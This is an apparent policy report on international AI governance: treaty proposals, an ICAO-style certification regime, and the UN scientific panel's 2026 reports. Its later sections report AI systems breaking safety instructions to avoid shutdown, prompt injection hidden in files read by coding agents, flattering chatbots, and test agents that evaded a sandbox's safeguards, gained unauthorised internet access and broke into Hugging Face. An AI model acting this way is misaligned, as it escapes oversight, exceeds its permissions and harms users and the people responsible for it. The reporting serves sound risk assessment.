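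Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would put the burden of proof on developers by requiring "affirmative evidence of safety". Uncertainty about a model's safety would then delay its release instead of delaying regulation. Aviation authorities already certify aircraft this way. AI developers, however, may be unable to meet the requirement even for a harmless model, because nobody yet knows how to design reliable and complete evaluations. How much delay is acceptable is a political question, which the Safety Report leaves to governments.

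### Which governments back it, and who uses it

Backing the Safety Report means nominating someone to its advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU did so (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The countries include Britain, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, so support extends well beyond the rich West.

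The United States is not among them, although it backed the January 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The American government has not explained why. It may have objected to the content, or it may simply have been withdrawing from international commitments, as it did from the IPCC in the same period.

American policy had already changed a year earlier. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration (Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won't Join International Treaty*). Britain didn't sign either but continued to support the Safety Report, so a government can evidently reject a political text on AI and still want a scientific assessment of the technology.

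The immediate effect on the report was small, because many of its writers work at American universities and institutes and the main American developers reviewed the draft. The political loss is greater, because most of the world's known computing power for frontier AI is in the United States, and American officials can now more easily dismiss the findings as other countries' opinion.

There is more evidence of governments distributing the report than of governments acting on it. Britain had the interim edition's executive summary translated into five other languages. The Australian government hosts the 2026 edition and the 2025 updates on its website, where it names its representative on the panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency (Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025)). The office of the report's chair, Bengio, expected the 2026 findings to inform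 discussions at the Delhi summit. Bengio told Transformer that he expected progress on informal coordination there, but no treaties.

The clearest link to legislation is indirect. In 2025 a group of experts advising California's governor cited the January edition in a report on frontier AI policy. State legislators drew on the group's advice for SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, which they passed that September. They had already debated a stricter bill in 2024, so they might well have passed some law on frontier AI without the January edition.

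## 2023 to 2025: designs for an aviation-style regime for AI, and the objections

A scientific assessment can warn governments about a dangerous kind of model, but it does not require anyone to test a model or delay its release. In the summer of 2023, while Britain was preparing the Bletchley summit, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would create such requirements. The IAIO would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the states that meet them.

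They call this approach jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would certify that a state's regulation meets a minimum standard, but would not certify companies or products. An AI developer would answer to its national regulator, as an airline does. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which runs large data centres and would need a licence under the plan.

### How the International AI Organization would work

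#### Standards and licences

The participating states would first agree on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues don't expect governments to agree on everything (Europe and the United States already differ on privacy), so the standards would start with threats to public safety, where governments' interests overlap most. Experts from AI companies would help write the standards, as aircraft makers do at ICAO, because most people who understand frontier models work for a few private firms.

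Each state would then put the standards into its own law. The method is open, but Trager and colleagues sketch one system with three kinds of licence:

- *Models.* A developer would need permission to train and release any model that takes more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 arithmetic operations. Before training, it would tell the regulator about the data, the method and the hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
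- *Companies.* A firm that trains large models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed the rules in the past.
- *Data centres.* An operator with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would have to account for the chips it buys, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

A developer that wanted to train a large model in secret would therefore need a data centre willing to risk its own licence.

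Besides licences, which apply before anything goes wrong, Trager and colleagues want national legislators to strengthen liability, the legal duty to pay for harm afterwards. In the United States, for example, people harmed by an AI product may struggle even to establish a right to sue.

#### Certification of states

IAIO examiners would check whether a state has the required laws and can reliably enforce them. A state without enough trained staff could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but only the state could impose penalties. Outside monitoring may also be more convincing than a state's own. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who pointed out that an inspection notice in a lift is less credible if the building's owner did the inspection.

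The IAIO would either certify a state or not, which resembles the FAA's two categories more than ICAO's percentage scores. It would also be stricter than ICAO, which lets a state that can't meet a standard declare a difference and remain in good standing. The IAIO would certify only states in "full compliance". States could choose how to reach the minimum, but they would lose the opt-out that made ICAO membership less risky.

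#### Trade restrictions

The IAIO could not punish anyone itself, so its members would ban imports of AI products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. If a company in a certified state built a medical app on a model from an uncertified state, other members would have to ban imports of the app.

Members could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states. Existing groups of states that control exports of weapons technology have a "no undercut" rule, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another. Trager and colleagues suggest an AI group could learn from such practices.

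Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes two levels of enforcement. In the basic version, each state chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its law before it can get a certificate. Sanctions are often weak because a government loses business by imposing them and would rather leave the job to others. The strong version addresses this by making the restrictions take effect unless a government acts to change the law.

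But the strong version needs more political will at the start. Trager and colleagues also concede that if one large market left, others might follow, and the regime could fall back to the basic version or collapse.

#### Secrets and a quick start

National regulators would inspect the leading developers, partly to protect trade secrets, because an international inspector who learned how a company trained its best model might pass the method to a rival state. The IAIO would still need some of that knowledge to write good standards. A state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, but the other members would then have to take it on trust.

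The plan needs no treaty, which Harack considers an advantage. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think that a few major players could start the regime and use their trade rules to draw others in. The full report asks governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. It cites the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month. But the delegates in Chicago could build on 25 years of international air rules under the Paris Convention, and AI regulators had nothing similar in 2023.

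### What it borrows from aviation, shipping and banking

Trager and colleagues borrowed features from three organisations. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

| Organisation | What it does | What the IAIO would borrow |
|---|---|---|
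| ICAO | Audits how states supervise aviation, while other states decide whose airlines may enter | Checks on states instead of companies, and technical panels that include industry |
| IMO | Audits states, while ports may detain or refuse ships from those that fall short | Penalties at the border, and help for states that lack expertise |
| FATF | Has officials from member states evaluate one another's countries, and lists those with weak controls | Tests of whether rules work in practice, and standards without a treaty |

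FATF is the best evidence that a body without a treaty can have influence. It has 39 members, but about 200 economies have taken up its recommendations, according to the political scientist Julia Morse in Microsoft's essay collection *Global Governance* (2024). Banks do much of the enforcing by charging clients from listed countries more and delaying their payments, so a listing costs a country money even if no government imposes a sanction.

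As evidence that such regimes succeed, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also report that countries' compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of the regime, and a country can comply with FATF's rules without reducing money laundering, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

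### Four institutions or four functions

A month or so earlier, Ho and colleagues had described four possible institutions for advanced AI. Three people worked on both papers, so the two are not independent of each other. The IAIO is a detailed version of the second institution on this list:

- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would build scientific consensus, as the IPCC does. Ho and colleagues doubt that a politically broad commission could do this well, because there was little research on the risks of advanced AI and the technology was changing so fast.
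- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its main difficulties would be keeping up with the technology, persuading states to join and deciding which AI systems to cover.
- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that companies serve poorly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. In doing so it might also spread dangerous abilities.
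- An *AI Safety Project* would bring researchers together with computing power and access to advanced models, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN. Developers might refuse that access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

The institutions could support one another. For example, states might accept the Governance Organization's rules in return for technology from the Collaborative. This would give a country without an AI industry a reason to join besides the threat of losing trade.

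Microsoft concluded from its collection that the choice of analogy matters less than the functions AI governance needs. It lists four: managing global risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to the technology. An organisation could perform several of these functions or share one with others. Microsoft would have to follow the rules, so it has an interest in how governments divide this work. But it also suggests licences for companies that provide computing power for AI, which would include Microsoft itself.

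Morse applies the same idea to choosing a model, arguing that governments should first ask which cooperation problem is most urgent. If they don't yet agree that AI is dangerous, something like the IPCC may suit them best. If they agree on the danger and good practice would be enough to avert it, they could copy the Basel Committee, in which central bankers and regulators set common standards for banks. If they expect some states to ignore the standards, they need outside enforcement like that behind ICAO and FATF.

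The choice is harder when governments disagree about which of these situations they are in. Those that doubt the danger will see an ICAO for AI as a trade barrier, and those that fear it will see an IPCC for AI as a way to delay action.

Comparisons can also be useful where two fields differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that some of the most useful lessons concern policies that would fail for AI. The clearest way to see how AI and aviation differ is to follow one rule through the whole procedure.

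### A hypothetical standard, from proposal to loss of market access

The standard, the dates and the state in this example are all invented. Suppose the IAIO adopted the following rule and used a procedure like ICAO's:

*Before a developer releases a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, independent evaluators must test whether it can help a person without expert training to make a biological weapon, and the national regulator must approve the release.*

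A government proposes the rule in January 2027. A panel of regulators, biologists and company engineers has to decide what counts as a release (for example, whether giving 50 business customers access does), who counts as independent, and which test result is too dangerous. The IAIO consults its members, revises the draft and adopts it by a two-thirds vote in January 2029. The rule applies from January 2030, to give states a year to prepare.

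In 2029, State A's parliament makes the evaluation a condition of its release licence. Other states take longer. In the United States, for instance, a regulator usually has to publish a draft rule and invite comments before it can put an international standard into force.

In March 2030 a developer in State A applies for a licence for its model. The evaluators ask volunteers to carry out a harmless substitute for one step in making a weapon, and give half of them access to the model. The volunteers with the model do much better, so the regulator refuses the licence until the developer has added safeguards and the evaluators have repeated the trial.

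IAIO examiners visit State A in 2031. They read the law, ask about the regulator's staff and go through its files, but don't test any models. They find that the regulator approved three other models after reading only the developers' own summaries of the test results. ICAO's auditors found a similar failing in Thailand in 2015.

The IAIO gives State A six months to correct this and then withdraws its certificate. Other members ban AI products from State A and stop selling it chips. The developer that passed a proper evaluation loses its foreign customers too, so it has a strong reason to press its government for a better regulator.

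The rule applies to developers through their own government, and the penalty gives that government a reason to act. But more than four years pass between the proposal and the first audit. By then, customers are already using the three models that the regulator barely checked, and any that are open-weight cannot be recalled.

### Objections to copying ICAO

#### AI crosses borders without landing

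A country can turn away an aircraft that needs to land there, but people in that country can use an AI model through a website or download it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export controls will have to develop further to deal with it.

Part of their answer is to regulate the things that do have a physical location. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, while running a finished model takes far less computing, so the best time to intervene is before or during training. For products, they use the example of timber, which certifiers track from forest to shop because legal and illegal timber look the same. Similar tracking records exist for digital files.

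This would work fairly well for large companies, which have offices, bank accounts and customers who want to stay within the law. It would work badly for open-weight models, because a programmer can download one from an uncertified state and use it to write part of an app, and the finished code may contain no sign of the model.

#### No accepted test shows that a model is safe

ICAO's engineers usually know how to measure what they regulate, and AI evaluators often don't. A certificate could therefore give buyers false confidence.

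Trager and colleagues reply that evaluators can already test for some dangers, such as whether a model gives instructions for terrorist attacks. They cite early tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models by the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit organisation. Microsoft suggests using the amount of computing used to train a model as a temporary guide to which models need closer examination. But governments disagreed about the threshold. The EU set it at 10^25 operations, while an American order of 2023, since revoked, set it at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have come under closer scrutiny in Europe but not in the United States.

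Morse points out that states have negotiated 13 international agreements against specific kinds of terrorism without agreeing on a definition of terrorism. This shows that states can act before they settle every concept. The precedent is less helpful for a release test, because a regulator has to approve or refuse a particular model on a particular day. Until evaluations improve, a standard can require developers to have their models tested independently, keep records and protect their systems, but a model that meets the standard may still be unsafe.

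#### Harm can arise inside a laboratory

A rule that governs release, like the hypothetical one above, comes too late if someone steals a model during development or if the developer loses control of it in a test. Trager and colleagues warn that merely creating a very capable model could be hazardous.

Their design deals with this objection better than most short descriptions of "an ICAO for AI" do. The model licence covers training as well as release, the company licence depends on security, and data centres must report large training runs. A regulator could therefore intervene before a dangerous model exists. It would need staff who can judge an unfinished model, and it would have to rely heavily on information from the developer, as the FAA relied on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX.

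#### Military use is excluded

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, just as the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. Trager and colleagues give three reasons. First, private companies lead the field. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Second, the main AI states were already discussing civilian rules. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules shouldn't have to wait for it. Trager and colleagues also expect civilian standards to influence military AI, since armed forces and civilian customers share many suppliers.

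The exclusion is riskier for AI than for aviation because an air force can use the same AI model that a company sells to the public, but it can't turn an airliner into a fighter. Trager and colleagues also define the boundary in two ways. One passage bases it on how people use the AI, and another on whether the state had the model built for sensitive purposes. Under the first definition, a commercial model could leave the regime when an army starts using it. Under the second, the model would stay in the regime, but a government could exempt a laboratory by taking direct control of it. States would need to agree on the boundary before signing.

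#### A few states hold the industry

Trade penalties work best on countries that need foreign markets and technology. The United States has most of the computing power and the leading designer of AI chips, so a ban on chip exports would do little to deter it. The threat to China is also weak, because the United States already restricts its access to chips. Trager and colleagues note that certification would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, since existing controls also depend on other considerations. China could therefore meet every standard and still be refused chips.

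They admit that the great powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They therefore propose to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and to start with a small group if necessary.

A small group of states may alienate the rest. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz also reports the criticism that clubs of technologically advanced states can deepen inequality between countries.

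Other states have some influence over the leaders in AI. American developers want foreign customers, and in aviation, most of the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. But airlines could fly other aircraft, while a government that banned the leading AI models would have to accept weaker ones or wait.

#### Trade bans may breach trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit discrimination against foreign products, but Trager and colleagues think the IAIO's bans could qualify for exceptions that protect life and health or essential security interests. They assume that trade law covers AI, which is debatable.

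A government that relied on the health exception might have to show that its ban passes a "necessity test". Judges would consider how important the ban's goal is, how much the ban contributes to that goal, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to pass if they effectively reduce risk. International standards would help, because WTO rules treat them as the preferred basis for technical restrictions.

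The result would probably depend on the product. A ban on an untested frontier model has a clear purpose, but a ban on a translation app would be harder to defend if the app used a small, harmless model and the only complaint was that its home state had no certificate. The importing state could test the app instead. Governments could reduce this legal risk by limiting the bans to frontier models and products built on them.

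#### One accident may be too large

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are in use, observes that the aviation system accepts some failures but invests heavily in learning from each. It adds that AI governance could do the same but has not yet committed to it.

This approach works well for harms that are limited and frequent. If an AI program gives a hospital wrong doses, investigators can find the cause and warn other hospitals. The approach fails for a harm so large that even one case would be unacceptable, such as an engineered pandemic. Investigators would learn the cause only after the damage was done, and might never have a chance to apply what they learned.

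Defenders can reply that smaller incidents often precede serious accidents. Regulators could require developers to report near misses, and the IAIO would collect information about emerging risks from all its members. That would help, but a serious accident might still come without warning. For the largest risks, governments would need to set safety requirements in advance, based on tests and theory. ICAO has much less experience with this than with learning from crashes.

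### The speed problem

Ho and colleagues listed slow standard-setting as a weakness in 2023. More recent measurements allow an estimate of how serious the problem is.

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of about four months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

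Over the two years (730 days) that ICAO typically takes to adopt a standard, the growth in task length is:

Growth = 2^(730 ÷ doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.7 | about 13-fold | 13 hours |
| Four months | 6 | 64-fold | 64 hours |
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 300-fold | 300 hours |

If a panel began its work when models could handle a one-hour task, then at the slowest rate of growth they could handle a long day's work by the time it finished. At the fastest rate, they could handle tasks that take a person more than seven working weeks. Models would improve further before a standard applied. The first tracking rule applied four years and eight months after the loss of flight MH370, and over such a period even a 196-day doubling time would mean about a 400-fold increase in the length of tasks models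 can handle.

These numbers depend on the trend continuing, and nobody knows whether it will. The UK institute's unrounded doubling time of 4.2 months gives 52-fold growth instead of 64-fold. METR lowered its values for some recent models by up to 20% in March 2026, so 89 days may be slightly too short. Handling tasks 13 times as long also doesn't necessarily make a model 13 times as dangerous.

METR (May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Of the three projections in the table, only the slowest stays below 16 hours. A standard that set different duties for models above, say, 40 hours would therefore depend on a measurement that METR could not yet make reliably.

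#### General duties and faster details

The usual reply is to put only general duties in the standard and keep the details in a separate document that experts can change quickly. ICAO already does some of this by publishing more detailed procedures alongside the annexes. In the hypothetical example, the standard would require independent evaluation of frontier models for serious dangers. A technical committee would decide which models count as frontier, which dangers to test for and which tests to use, and could change its decisions within weeks.

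Trager and colleagues favour something similar. They expect the computing threshold to need regular adjustment because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with fewer operations. They also think a private or public-private organisation could revise its rules faster than a UN agency. Ho and colleagues suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting smaller groups of states deal with urgent risks first.

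This would remove much of the delay, but it would move power from governments to the committee. If the committee can change what a developer must do, a state that accepts the general duty also accepts future rules it hasn't seen, as members of the Paris Convention did. States could limit this power, for example by letting a majority of members overturn a decision within 60 days. The committee would also need experts from AI companies, who would then help write the tests for their own companies' products.

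Regulators would have to keep up as well. If the list of tests changed every two months, a national authority with ten specialists might spend most of its time learning new methods. Audits would also go out of date sooner, because examiners would have checked the state against an earlier list.

Informal bodies are not always fast either. Morse praises the Basel Committee for responding quickly to the 2008 financial crisis, which she says it could do because no treaty constrained it, but by her account it published the new standards in 2011. Three years is quick for banking rules, but it is longer than the two years ICAO typically takes.

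Faster procedures also do not speed up research. In the hypothetical example, the committee could add a new danger to its list in a fortnight, but the evaluators would still have to design a trial, recruit volunteers and find out whether the result means anything. Until then, a regulator could either delay the release or allow it without a valid test, so the general duty would have to specify which.

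## 2025 to 2026: the UN scientific panel on AI

An aviation-style regulator for AI is still only a proposal, but governments have set up a scientific panel. The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's 40 members. The Panel publishes an assessment every year, and governments neither negotiate nor approve the text. The Panel can therefore work much faster than the IPCC, but governments have less reason to treat its findings as their own.

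### From the Global Digital Compact to the first meeting

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology, and promised in it to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss policy. Diplomats negotiated the details from a first draft dated 19 March 2025. The General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote.

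The appointment of the Panel's members met more opposition. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. A few months earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

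This objection fits a regulator better than the Panel, which summarises research and controls nothing. But the American vote against the Panel was part of a pattern, as between early January and mid-February 2026 the government also announced that it would leave the IPCC and declined to back the Safety Report. Two American scientists are still members of the Panel, whose experts come from 37 countries. Only China and Germany have as many members.

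### The dispute over a role for governments

According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance, and more influence over who became a member. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so his account comes from one side of the dispute.

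The positions partly reverse those of the 1980s, when the United States insisted on a role for governments in assessing climate science. Bert Bolin argued that many countries distrust assessments made without them. Developing countries could now make the same argument about AI, since most have few specialists of their own who could check an assessment's findings.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise while the talks were still going on. The March draft contained an advisory committee of 40 people, elected by the General Assembly but serving in a personal capacity, and an expert committee of 20. Morse and her co-authors wanted states to fill the first committee:

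- An *Advisory Council* of 40 member states, elected for three years, would approve the choice of experts and the final report. The leading AI countries would normally have seats.
- An *Expert Committee* of 15 to 20 people without current ties to governments or industry would write the yearly report.
- Four *working groups* of 15 to 20 specialists would each report twice a year. They would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use for sustainable development.

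The experts' wording would stand unless two thirds of the Council voted to change it, which would take 27 votes if all 40 states voted. Any single state could add a footnote recording its disagreement, but it could not hold up approval of a sentence as it can at the IPCC. Under this rule, the governments that objected to the income-group charts in 2014 would have needed the support of two thirds of the Council to change them. Without it, they could only have added a footnote.

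Morse and colleagues argued that indirect political influence would make countries more likely to consider a panel's work relevant, and that support from member states would increase its effect on policy. Their argument implies a risk that governments would ignore a panel that left them out, though they did not predict this.

IPCC rules bar governments from approving a sentence that contradicts the underlying chapters, but the proposal contains no similar rule. A large enough coalition could therefore replace a well-supported finding with one it preferred, unless at least 14 states sided with the experts.

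Governments chose a simpler structure, a single body of 40 experts without a council of states. This was largely what the richer countries wanted.

### Rules left to the members

Resolution 79/325 does not specify how the Panel should decide its rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The IPCC's plenary writes that body's rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, whereas the UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write and apply the Panel's rules. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

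All sides in the negotiations wanted the Panel to be independent of the technology industry, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Members promise not to accept instructions from any government or other source in their Panel work, but their employers still pay their salaries.

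Morse and colleagues proposed keeping current industry employees off the Expert Committee and allowing up to three in each working group, or 15 to 20% of its members. They make up 10% of the actual Panel. The Panel needs some industry knowledge, as ICAO's technical panels do. But a company scientist may not be free to share the company's information, so the Panel could take on a conflict of interest without gaining that information.

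Governments also tried to protect the Panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for donations and for responsibility over AI. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies, and the drafting staff answer to the Panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private American foundation, gave money or other help for the first report.

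### How the design differs from the IPCC's

| | IPCC | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments | 40 experts, in a personal capacity |
| Who chooses the experts | An elected Bureau, for each report | The UN General Assembly, for three years |
| Main reports | A full set every six to seven years | One every year |
| Shorter products | Special reports, which take almost three years | Thematic briefs, as issues arise |
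| Government approval | Line by line for summaries | None |
| Outside review | Three rounds of comments on the 2021 physical science report | Wider consultation planned after the first report |
| Policy recommendations | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Much of the time the Panel saves comes from leaving out some review. According to Oweke, the Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports.

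Resolution 79/325 also limits the Panel to the non-military domain, so it does not assess autonomous weapons, other military AI, or the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. This limit makes cooperation easier, as the exclusion of military aircraft did at Chicago in 1944. But a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's power grid. The Panel can describe that ability but not assess how armed forces might use it.

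### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue. The panel's members first met in March. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and Ressa said at the launch that they wrote the text in about a month and a half. The report has 58 pages and 386 references, about a quarter as many of each as the 2026 Safety Report.

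It is much broader than the Safety Report, however, and its seven domains include health, education, human rights and culture. One example concerns Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translation software turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides. Such errors matter to a health ministry that uses the software, but an assessment confined to emerging risks at the frontier could easily miss them.

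#### What it found about risk

The UN Panel warns chiefly that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Its members were most concerned about agents, AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. They found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that agents already sometimes break them. In laboratory tests, some systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

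Attackers can also turn agents against their users. Attackers hid commands in documents and code that widely used programming agents were likely to read, and in some tests up to 84% of the attempts succeeded. So a person who asks such an agent to install a program may let a stranger run commands on the same computer.

Other findings concern people who never use an agent. Additional training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. Chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs have been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. In 11 countries of the global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised fakes.

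#### A "broad consensus" without a count

The members "affirm their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (they presumably meant "unanimous"). No member has to endorse every point. Ressa described the text differently at the launch, calling it "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of the members' concern rather than its ceiling, according to a United Nations transcript.

These two descriptions don't quite match. The disclaimer would be unnecessary if everyone agreed on every finding, and if some members disagreed, readers can't tell whether 39 experts or 25 support a particular sentence. The disclaimer is useful because it lets 40 people from very different fields publish on time without giving each a veto. But even a simple count of the members who supported each main finding would have given governments more information.

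Drafting by negotiation may also have made the report cautious. Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Brysse and colleagues had described similar caution among climate scientists.

#### Uncertainty and disagreement

The UN Panel did not adopt a scale like the IPCC's for likelihood or confidence. Its summary warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and also says that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" for some researchers who screen scientific papers. It uses "may" for both a possible future disaster and an uncertain measurement without giving a probability or confidence level for either, so a minister can't tell from the wording which claim has better evidence.

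The members show disagreement mainly by setting conflicting studies side by side. Some economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others expect it to make the whole economy 5 to 7% larger. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. These estimates measure different things, but their range is a reason for a finance ministry not to plan around any one of them.

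The report is less balanced on loss of control. The panel explains why the risk grows as agents become more independent, but does not present the case of researchers who consider the danger remote. In September, Bengio said that experts still disagree about what can be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence.

#### Gaps the members admit, and errors they missed

The UN Panel lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. One is biological and chemical misuse by people outside governments. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous agents, but the Panel doesn't know how large the risk is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The Panel also lacks standard measurements of AI's environmental effects. Much of the economic research covers rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, while two thirds of the world's workers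 live elsewhere.

The text shows signs of the short schedule. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. A later chapter puts the figure at roughly 60%, counts from 1940 and specifies that it applies to the United States. Someone who read only the summary could mistake an American estimate for a global one. An outside reviewer would probably have noticed this, although the IPCC's glacier error shows that authors can ignore reviewers.

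The members also cite the 2026 Safety Report for several of their main points about risk, including the evidence dilemma, and the two reports share a chair. A government should therefore not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

#### Where description becomes advice

At the launch, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

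The authors did not always keep to this rule. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between developers, governments and scientists. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, Ressa also said that the risks were already "too high", which is a political judgement rather than a scientific one. Government delegates at the IPCC would probably have challenged all three statements. Their approval sessions are slow, but make it harder for authors to slip advice into a scientific text.

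### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Both counts far exceed the 29 countries that nominated experts for the 2026 Safety Report.

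The Panel had one hour on the first morning of the programme to present its findings, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ministers then moved on to their own speeches and to sessions on subjects such as unequal access to AI. They had no procedure for accepting the report, and governments had only five days to study it and prepare a position.

The meeting's two co-chairs wrote a summary, which does not commit any government to anything. CADE lists its recurring themes as narrowing the gap in access to AI, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. The list does not include loss of control. Several of the themes match findings in the report, but developing countries had made access a priority long before the Panel existed. So far there is more evidence that the Panel informed the discussion than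 that it changed anyone's position.

People outside the Dialogue have begun to use the report. In November 2026 the UN, UNESCO and Brazil launched guidance on climate information at the COP31 climate conference. They quoted the Panel's observation that AI produces fluent text more easily than factual text (allAfrica). The quotation is an early sign of authority, though the guidance is voluntary.

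### The first thematic brief

The Panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026. About ten weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after getting around the safeguards of a cybersecurity test and gaining internet access without permission. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

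The members concluded that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices, but the members were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on the brief, adds that the members did not predict a severe loss of control and did not take their uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

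In February, the Safety Report had judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. The incident involved later systems, and the Panel's brief also defines loss of control more broadly. Its definition covers any case where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, even if they could still regain control. OpenAI did stop its agents, so the incident may count as a loss of control under the Panel's definition but not under the Safety Report's. A shared definition would make the two groups' findings easier to compare.

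On the day of the brief, several members also warned against apocalyptic language about AI. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Ressa and Bengio, neither of whom works for an AI developer, made similar points.

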